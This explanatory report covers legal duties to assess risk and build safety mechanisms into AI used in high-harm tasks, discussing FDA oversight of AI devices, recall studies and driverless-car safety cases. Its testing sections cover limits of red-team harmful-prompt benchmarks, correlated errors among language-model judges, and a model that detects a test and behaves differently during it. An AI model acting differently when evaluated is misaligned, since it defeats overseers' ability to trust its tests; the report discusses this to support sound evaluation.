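# Mandatory safety mechanisms and regular risk assessments for AI used in high-harm tasks

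## What a legal duty to assess risk and build in safety consists of

Some AI systems do work in which a bad output can hurt people, such as recommending drug doses, steering cars, screening job applicants and answering questions about chemistry and biology. A number of laws and bills require the companies and agencies behind such systems to build in safety mechanisms and carry out risk assessments. Safety mechanisms are technical or organisational features that prevent, limit or stop harm, such as a hard limit on what the system can do, a check by a person or a shutdown function. In a risk assessment, someone identifies the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each, decides whether the risk is acceptable and writes all of this down. Regulators of medical devices, machinery, food and chemical plants have worked with both for decades, and the drafters of AI laws have copied from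 them, in places almost word for word.

### High-harm tasks and bad outputs

A high-harm task is one in which an AI system's failure or misuse can cause death, serious injury, major loss or a serious breach of rights. The level of harm depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. A harm can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. A software error may wrongly refuse benefit payments to ten thousand families in a week, causing hardship, but the agency can pay the arrears later. A fatal overdose affects only one patient but is irreversible. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, a copy of the EU AI Act's provision on adding new high-risk uses, lists all three factors among those the European Commission must weigh, along with whether a person can override the system and whether people can opt out of the outcome. Under this provision,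 harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

A faulty output is wrong for its purpose, as when a program that reads scans misses a tumour. A dangerous output can cause harm whether or not it is correct, and the standard example is accurate instructions for a weapon. A system can therefore become more accurate and more dangerous at the same time. Some outputs are both faulty and dangerous, such as a tenfold overdose. To find a faulty output, a tester needs the right answer to compare it with. This comparison does not help with weapon instructions, which may be dangerous because they are correct, so the tester has to judge what someone could do with them.

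There are three ways to find either kind. Before release, developers and outside testers can test the system, though tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. For general-purpose models, a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do is called a model evaluation. After release, the provider can collect and analyse data on how the system performs, which product law calls post-market monitoring. This works only where the provider can learn the outcomes, and a software company may not have the information about them that a hospital may have. People who see something go wrong can also file incident reports, but these come after the harm, and only if someone connects it with the system.

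### The parts of a duty

A complete duty specifies seven things. The first is whom it binds, which may be the provider (which develops the system or puts it on the market) or the deployer (which uses it in its own work). The provider can change the software, but only a deployer such as a hospital knows its own working conditions, for example that its night shift has no pharmacist. The second is which safety mechanisms the system must have, and whether the law names them or leaves the choice to the company. The third is what the assessment must cover, and the fourth is the reassessment trigger, the event or interval that obliges someone to assess again. The fifth is who evaluates the result, which may be the company itself, a public authority or an independent body that conducts a third-party audit. Product law often calls for a conformity assessment, a procedure that shows before sale or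 use that the product meets the requirements. The sixth is what the company must report, including how grave an event has to be to count as a serious incident. The seventh is what follows if the company fails in any of this, which may be a fine, a recall, a ban on sale or no consequence at all.

A law can require a company to write a safety plan without requiring it to follow the plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), a study of American rules on food, chemical accidents and pollution, describes a Massachusetts law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the company does not have to follow it and the public cannot read it. Regulators also evaluate plans at different times. Canadian regulators approve a fish processor's safety plan before it takes effect, while the US Food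 and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan during inspections. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the FDA did not have enough money to approve every plan beforehand.

### The order of controls

In product law, "safety first" usually means taking safety measures in a set order. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which governs medical devices, requires manufacturers to choose their measures "in the following order of priority". They must first eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture. For risks they cannot eliminate, they must then, where appropriate, add protection, including alarms. Warnings and training come last. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets the same sequence for machinery makers; in the copy that Certifico publishes, the steps apply "in the order given". The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems,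 in the European Commission's *Article 9*, repeat the three steps without the phrase about priority.

A robot arm illustrates the reasoning. An arm too weak to break a bone is safe even if the people around it are careless. A strong arm behind a fence is safe until somebody leaves the gate open. A strong arm with a warning sign is safe only as long as everyone reads the sign and remembers it. Each safeguard depends on more people and more things going right than the one before. Each also tends to be cheaper, so the law has to fix the order, because manufacturers free to choose would often choose the warning sign.

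The medical device regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so a manufacturer need not remove a feature that saves more patients than it injures. The manufacturer must judge the remaining risk, called the residual risk, acceptable both for each hazard and for the device as a whole, and must tell users about it. The regulation's general requirements don't set a number for "acceptable". *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes to fill the same gap in the AI Act with a standard from older safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable". This standard requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth, so the company has to spend more when the possible harm is worse.

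### A risk assessment worked through

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risk assessment into identifying the risks and analysing their likelihood and severity. The device regulation also requires controlling the risks, monitoring what happens in use, and correcting both the estimates and the controls. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

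Suppose a hospital group uses an AI tool that recommends drug doses. The assessors first identify the hazard, a dose large enough to injure the patient, and the ways it could happen. Someone might enter a weight in pounds where the tool expects kilograms, or a kidney test might be missing from the record. A nurse might also use the tool for a child although the provider designed it for adults. The regulation requires the provider to include this misuse in the risk assessment because it is foreseeable.

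The next step is to estimate how often a dangerous dose gets through. The tool makes 200,000 recommendations a year and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, which gives 20 a year. A pharmacist reviews every one and catches nine in ten, leaving 2. The dispensing software's hard dose limit then blocks 80% of what the pharmacist missed, leaving 0.4 a year, or one dangerous dose every two and a half years.

The last step is to decide whether 0.4 is acceptable, which the assessors cannot do by arithmetic alone. They have to ask how many of those patients would die, how many dosing errors the doctors made before they had the tool, and whether a further control is available at a reasonable price. The order of controls also requires them to ask, before they rely on the pharmacist at all, whether the provider could remove the hazard by design, for instance by leaving out the few drugs for which a small excess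 is deadly.

The result depends heavily on the share of errors that each check misses. If a tired pharmacist catches eight in ten errors instead of nine, the residual risk doubles to 0.8 dangerous doses a year. The multiplication also assumes that the dose limit works as well on the errors the pharmacist missed as it does on errors in general. It may not, because a hard limit stops absurdly large doses, which a pharmacist notices anyway. If the pharmacist misses only the subtle errors and the limit misses them too, 2 dangerous doses a year get through, five times the estimate.

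AI systems used as safety checks can make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine language models judged the same items. Their errors coincided so often that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. A company that uses several AI filters and calculates their combined reliability as if their errors were independent may overstate its safety margin.

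If the hospital counted only injuries, it would learn slowly which figure is right. If the true residual rate is 0.4 dangerous doses a year, the chance of a year without one is about 67%, and if the true rate is 2, the chance is still about 14%. The hospital would learn much more by counting the errors that the pharmacist intercepts. If the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is right, there should be about 18 of them a year, so if the pharmacist logs 40, the assessors can correct the estimate before anyone comes to harm. This is a good reason for a law to require monitoring as well as incident reports.

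### The rule of three

The whole calculation depends on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which the provider can support before release only by testing. How much testing does that take?

Suppose the tool goes through n test cases without one dangerous recommendation. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent of one another, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

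(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Showing at that confidence level that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number as 29,956. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to roughly 47,000 trials.

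This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for medicine in 1983. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons to correct the habit of assuming a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Drug companies already use it. When no patient in a trial had a certain side effect, regulatory guidance is to set the upper limit of the risk at three divided by the number of patients, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

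Under the rule, a provider that reports 3,000 test cases without a failure has shown only that the dose tool's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The tool could still make up to 200 dangerous recommendations a year, where the assessment assumed 20. Its actual failure rate may well be much lower, but the test is too small to show that.

Kaur applied the same reasoning to the standard collections of harmful prompts that companies use to test whether a language model refuses. One widely used collection has 520 prompts. A perfect score on it puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the rate of harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would still get a perfect score 59% of the time. The largest of the eight collections Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur still sees value in such tests for more common harms. If a harm appears once in 100 prompts, a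 test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of missing it. For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks testers should look for other evidence rather than ask for longer lists.

Skilled attackers can supply some of this evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of experts succeeds against nine in ten unsafe models and only one in ten safe ones. A single failed attempt by that team is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. The failure is informative because the two success rates differ so much. If a team can break every model, safe or unsafe, its success doesn't help distinguish between them.

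Kaur also calculates how the burden of proof should grow as releasing an unsafe model becomes more harmful relative to delaying a safe one. Suppose the tester initially thinks a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a rate half that size are equally likely, and only the lower rate counts as safe. If a wrong release is ten times as bad as a needless delay, the tester needs 46,049 clean trials before release is the better choice. If it is a hundred times as bad, the tester needs 92,097. This tenfold increase in relative harm only doubles the testing required, so catastrophic risks are hard to test for mostly because they are rare.

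### When the trials are not independent

The rule of three applies only to independent trials, and trials in AI tests often aren't independent because test writers tend to produce many variations on a few ideas. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) points out that near-duplicates in a cluster add little information beyond the first, so the real sample is smaller than it appears. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. With clusters of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 30,000 trials then count as about 8,800, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900. Kaur, who uses these cluster figures, warns that the correction is an approximation. The dependence is more extreme when an expert adapts each attack to the last answer, and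 a hundred such attempts count as one trial.

Software in operation raises the same difficulty. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that engineers usually justify assuming independence by saying that demands on the system are rare and that everything resets in between. It warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The dose tool has no such reset if a faulty laboratory feed supplies wrong kidney values for a week. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied examples from nuclear power and self-driving cars and found that, in some scenarios, a spotless record should give an assessor less confidence than a record with a few failures. A possible explanation is that when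 outcomes are correlated, a long run of successes may be a single piece of luck. They also found that the independence assumption is sometimes harmless, so an assessor has to check each case.

Independent trials can still test the wrong thing. Kaur compared two well-known collections of test prompts with 9,089 real questions from users and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. The comparison covers ordinary users, and real attackers may write prompts much more like the test ones. A model may also detect a test and behave differently during it, in which case even a million trials without a failure would show only how it behaves when tested.

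### When to assess again

Test results apply only to the version tested and the conditions in which it was run. After an update, or a move from an adult ward to a children's ward, a provider cannot assume that the results of the 30,000 trials still hold. Duties of this kind therefore require reassessment at fixed intervals or after certain events.

Reassessment at fixed intervals can catch slow changes that nobody notices, such as a patient population that gets older from year to year. But it lets a provider replace the model the day after an assessment and run the new one unexamined until the next. Requiring reassessment after events such as a model change addresses this problem, but someone has to recognise the event and acknowledge it, and a company that wants to avoid a new assessment has an incentive to call its update minor. American rules on hazardous chemicals combine the two approaches.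 As Coglianese and Lazer describe them, companies must certify their operating procedures every year, arrange compliance audits every three years, and revise the procedures when the process, the technology or the state of knowledge changes. The general requirements of the EU's device regulation call for "regular systematic updating" without specifying an interval.

Researchers on self-driving cars are still studying how much of the safety evidence gathered before a software update remains valid after it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews methods that give credit for safe driving before an update, provided that the assessor can justify assuming that the update made the software better. Without that assumption, the count of safe driving may have to restart from zero. The review also describes how to collect evidence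 without exposing many people to risk, by releasing the software in stages, keeping the risk small at the start, and expanding as the record of safe operation grows.

### Why a legislature might not wait for lawsuits

These requirements cost money. A legislature could instead leave companies unregulated and let injured people sue. The fear of paying damages would then make companies careful without any required paperwork. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the classic economic analysis of this choice, identifies four factors that should decide it: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm in full, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

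The case for setting safety rules in advance is stronger when a company could not pay for the harm it causes or might never be sued for it. Suppose a company has assets of $10 million and its product has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year, or $5,000 if only half of such cases would succeed in court. A safety mechanism that removes the risk for $100,000 a year would benefit society, but the company will not buy it because it costs more than the company expects to lose. Both problems can arise with AI used in high-harm tasks. A catastrophe could cause more damage than any company is worth. Smaller harms may not lead to a lawsuit because the victims don't know what happened. A patient who gets too large a dose was already ill and may never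 suspect the software, and a rejected job applicant seldom learns the reason.

Differences in knowledge and running costs tend to favor lawsuits over regulation. An AI company usually knows its system better than any official does, and an official who knows little may demand the wrong precautions. Courts also examine conduct only after harm has occurred, while inspectors have to check everyone. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* shows in a simple model that this makes negligence law inherently cheaper to enforce.

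*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk as it should, because the regulator lacks knowledge and the threat of suit is too weak, and that using both is generally better. In the working-paper version of the 1984 article, Shavell (1983) singles out activities with significant hazards to health or the environment as ones the state should constrain directly. High-harm AI tasks fit that description fairly well. But the regulator still lacks knowledge, which affects what sort of rule to write.

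### Prescribing a technology, a result or a process

Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage of a company's work they regulate. A technology-based rule prescribes what the company must install or do, such as putting a hard limit in every dose tool. A performance-based rule prescribes a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. For example, it might require that no more than 1 recommendation in 10,000 be dangerous. A management-based rule prescribes planning, such as requiring the company to identify the hazards, choose controls, monitor them and keep records.

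Technology-based rules suit industries in which companies are similar and methods change slowly. Elsewhere, they require too much of some companies and too little of others, and they remove the incentive to look for better methods. AI methods change from month to month, so a rule that names a technique may be out of date before it takes effect. A simple requirement, such as a shutdown function, stays relevant for longer.

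Performance-based rules let each company choose the cheapest way to reach the required result, but they work only if someone can measure that result. This is difficult for rare harms because, by the rule of three, every new version could need another 30,000 clean trials. Coglianese and Lazer found the same problem with chemical plants, where there is no laboratory test for safe handling and accidents are too rare to measure safety by.

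That leaves management-based rules, which Coglianese and Lazer recommend where companies differ widely and results are hard to measure. AI meets both conditions, and much of the law on it takes this form, including the EU's high-risk rules and the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. The state laws call for safety frameworks and regular reports from the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

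Under this approach, a company can produce the required documents without making its product safe. Coglianese and Lazer found troubling evidence of this in the American food industry. The FDA inspected fish processors once a year and looked at one product line each time. In about half of the inspections that line was not running, so the inspectors read paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors still had plans that did not comply with it. Meat inspectors were in the plants all the time, but they could only check whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good, and two large offices expected to need up to five more years to review the plans they had. The rule also relies on the company knowing its own hazards best, so the company can leave a hazard out of the plan if no one else can see it.

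Outside auditors can make up for a shortage of inspectors, and specialist auditors may understand the systems better than officials do. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, and the regulator then has to check on both the company and the auditor.

A legislature can combine different kinds of rules. It can prescribe a technology for one part of a problem and a process for another, or include a performance test in a management duty. The EU's high-risk rules include such a test, requiring systems to be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The article gives no figures, so the provider or a standards body has to choose them. Their choice also determines how much testing is needed, since showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

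## AI medical devices in the United States: approval, planned updates and recalls

The FDA authorised its first AI medical devices in 1995, two systems that screened for cervical cancer. Its list now has at least 1,357 AI devices, twice as many as at the end of 2022, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation that Tuoi Tre News republished. American law puts most duties for these devices on the manufacturer.

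FDA's *Regulatory Controls* explains that the agency assigns each type of device to one of three classes, with stricter controls for higher risk. Class I covers low to moderate risk. Makers of oxygen masks, for example, must follow good manufacturing practice, keep records and report adverse events, but most class I products can be sold without a submission to the FDA. Class II covers moderate to high risk and adds special controls for the type of device, such as a particular performance test. Class III covers high risk and requires premarket approval. ISPOR's *Medical Devices and in Vitro Diagnostics* reports that about 47% of devices are in class I and 43% in class II.

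The evidence required depends on the route to market. Premarket approval requires scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is reasonably safe and effective. Most class II devices take an easier route, the 510(k), in which the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety. A new type of device with no predicate can take a third route, De Novo, if its risk is low or moderate.

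Nearly all AI devices have been cleared through the 510(k) pathway, which does not require prospective testing on people (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). The maker compares its device with an existing product, called the predicate, which may contain no AI. So although a device's class depends on the harm it could cause, the amount of clinical evidence depends largely on which predicate the maker can find. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that this traditional approach was "not up to the task" for AI.

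### Decision software that escapes review

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reviews. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline, and it must support a health professional rather than a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

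A program that reads scans always counts as a device. A tool may be exempt if it suggests a drug dose to a pharmacist based on the patient's weight and kidney function, and shows its reasoning. If it is exempt, the FDA does not review it before sale, and its developer has no duty to file device reports afterwards.

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. It had previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Under a policy of "enforcement discretion", it now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other criteria, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's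 Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found that many of the existing policies remained in place. The change still matters for safety because the exemption relies on a professional checking the software's reasoning, and a busy doctor may find it easier to accept a single recommendation than to choose from a list.

Generative AI fits the classes poorly, since one model can answer a billing question and recommend a treatment in the same conversation. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that proposes judging the risk of generative AI devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports both criteria but wants the FDA to refine them (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's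 *GenAI*, and plans to draft guidance in the fiscal year that began in October.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the FDA before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Such changes are rare for a hip implant, but AI developers may want to retrain a model every few months, and a separate review each time would delay improvements and take up the FDA's time. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise future changes together with the device, through a predetermined change control plan.

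FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer first lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then writes a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks. The current version (2025) keeps the same three parts.

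The FDA recommends that an update plan contain a short list of changes that the maker can test. Retraining on new data from the same kind of patient usually qualifies, as does support for another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

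The plan partly solves a problem with event-based reassessment, where a company can call a major update minor. The FDA and the maker agree beforehand which updates will need reassessment, much as EU law does not count planned changes as a "substantial modification". But the maker still runs the tests, decides whether the model passed and files the result in its own records. It should summarise the changes in its next submission, though the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

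Much therefore depends on the first review, and the FDA has lost some of the people who could do it. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit were laid off or left in early 2025. A health department spokesperson said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products and is still recruiting.

### A retrained X-ray model

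One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and to extend the software to new X-ray machines. The FDA gives no figures, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose the original model finds 85% of misplaced tubes. The plan requires a test on 400 new X-rays of misplaced tubes, from hospitals that did not supply the training data. The retrained model passes only if the 95% confidence interval for the share of misplaced tubes it finds lies entirely above 88%. It must also flag no more than 10% of correctly placed tubes, because a model that flagged every image would find every misplaced tube but be useless for sorting the queue.

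The retrained model finds 368 of the 400, or 92%. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400), about 1.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 89% to 95%. If the model also flags only 8% of the correct tubes, it passes, and the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. With 100 X-rays and the same 92%, the interval would start below 87% and the model would fail. Even the larger test gives little information about rare failures, because by the rule of three, 400 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 130.

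If it uses the same images to train the model to detect a collapsed lung, the maker needs a new submission because the plan did not include that function. In the FDA's example, this is true even though the new function is as accurate as the old one. The FDA has not examined how the maker decides which X-rays show a collapsed lung, or what happens to a patient when the software misses one.

A planned change also requires a new submission if the maker doesn't carry it out the way the plan describes. In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in the protocol.

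### Reports after sale

Once a device is in use, the law relies on people to report harm. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* and LegalFix's *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*, a copy of the federal rule, give these deadlines, which run from the day the reporter becomes aware of the event:

| Who reports | Event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
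| Manufacturer | Event requiring action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 work days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |

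Hospitals can choose whether to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. Doctors' offices are exempt from the reporting rules for hospitals. If reports or the maker's own checks reveal a defect, the maker usually recalls the device voluntarily, and the FDA can order a recall if the maker refuses. A software recall often means correcting the product rather than returning it.

### Drift and the Epic sepsis model

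A device can start to perform worse without any change to its software, which engineers call performance drift. For example, a model might catch 90% of patients with a disease and wrongly flag 10% of those without it. In a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it produces 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so half the alarms are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 have it, the model produces 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so fewer than one in six are correct. New equipment can also make a model perform worse, for example if a scanner produces sharper images than those the model was trained on.

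A sepsis predictor from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, is the best-known case of a model that performed worse in a hospital than its developer had reported. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals had the model, which the FDA had not reviewed. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

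Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 33% of them and missed 1,709. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, but only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63 at ranking patients with sepsis above those without it. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The study covers a single hospital system and cannot show whether the model's performance declined over time or was always poor there. In either case, the hospital could find out only by comparing the model's scores with what happened to its patients.

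These figures are for an old version. Epic released a new one in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use, as STAT reported that October. In guidance issued the same year, the FDA treated software that raises alarms about sepsis as a device, and in 2024 it authorised an AI sepsis test from another company, Prenosis.

The FDA now wants makers to monitor their AI devices for drift (Hogan Lovells, *AI as health care*). The agency's guidance on managing these devices over their whole life has been in draft since January 2025, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists the final version among its priorities for fiscal 2027.

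### What the recall studies found

Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Counting each pairing of a device and a recall number as one recall, they found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of the total. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general.

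That early cluster looks real, because it remains in the study's survival analysis, which allows for the fact that devices cleared in 2023 had no time to be recalled late. The analysis estimates that 3.4% of devices have a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two fifths of the devices recalled within five years are recalled in the first.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests or making clearances expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

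A later study makes the link between validation and recalls less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference. Neither study can show that testing prevents recalls, since makers that test their products may also be more careful in other ways.

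### Surgical injuries and the makers' replies

The most serious allegations in the Reuters investigation concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the device's first three years or so, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured. Two of them allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued.

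Integra LifeSciences, which bought the product in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused the injuries. Acclarent, the Integra subsidiary named in the suits, denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. The rise in reports is a reason to investigate, but nobody can tell whether the injury rate rose without knowing the number of operations before and after 2021.

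Other makers also dispute what the reports imply. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and found one missed event and no harm to patients. It said some of the others resulted from how data was displayed. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect software mislabelled body parts in fetal ultrasound images. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

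### Do incident reports undercount AI errors?

Critics of incident reporting argue that it misses many AI errors because clinicians cannot tell that the software caused them. Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, and at least 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. This share is hard to interpret because the other reports may concern broken cables and dead batteries, or may include AI errors that the reporter did not recognise.

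The Medtronic case suggests that reports can also overstate how often devices fail. If the company's review is right, 15 of the 16 alleged misses did not occur. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and a surgeon who injures a patient may have a reason to blame the navigation system.

The critics are probably right about missed diagnoses, though. Everyone in the room notices when an instrument punctures an artery, but when software overlooks a small tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, the patient goes home, and a cancer diagnosis two years later looks like bad luck. The Michigan researchers found the 1,709 missed sepsis cases by reviewing every hospital stay, including those with no alert. Incident reports could not have shown that number, because they do not record how many patients the software assessed or how many cases it missed.

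The FDA's guidance on change control plans suggests that makers explain how they will track misdiagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event. A maker that includes this in its plan must do what it promised, but the suggestion does not apply to makers without a plan. Hospitals have no duty to tell anyone about a suspected misdiagnosis that did not involve death or serious injury.

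## Automated driving: safety cases, crash reports and recalls

A car crash is much easier to notice than a missed diagnosis, so road regulators learn of serious failures sooner than the FDA does. Judging safety before release is harder, because a driverless car can meet countless situations and deaths are so rare per mile that no company can measure its cars' death rate by testing. Europe and the United Nations therefore ask the manufacturer for a safety case, while the United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and relies on crash reports and recalls.

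### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough in stated conditions. These conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, include the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the system is meant to drive. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) lists the evidence a regulator should receive: a description of the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the test results and the company's arrangements for managing safety. The company must add a "safety argument" explaining why this evidence together supports the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

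Suppose a company wants to run a shuttle in a town centre, in daylight, at up to 20 miles an hour. One of its claims is that the shuttle will not hit a pedestrian who steps out between parked vans. As evidence, it offers 200 track runs with a dummy, 100,000 simulated runs with different gaps and walking speeds, and logs from real streets. To rely on the simulated runs, the company has to show from the track runs that the simulated brakes stop the shuttle in the same distance as the real ones, and from the street logs that the simulated pedestrians walk as real ones do. If it later wants to drive at night, it has to redo every part of the safety case that depends on the cameras.

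### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement on the mutual recognition of vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

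A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect around the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, in about a month. The global version is not directly binding on any country. Each country either starts its own process for incorporating it or explains in writing why it cannot, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The law firm Sidley says the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its own regulations.

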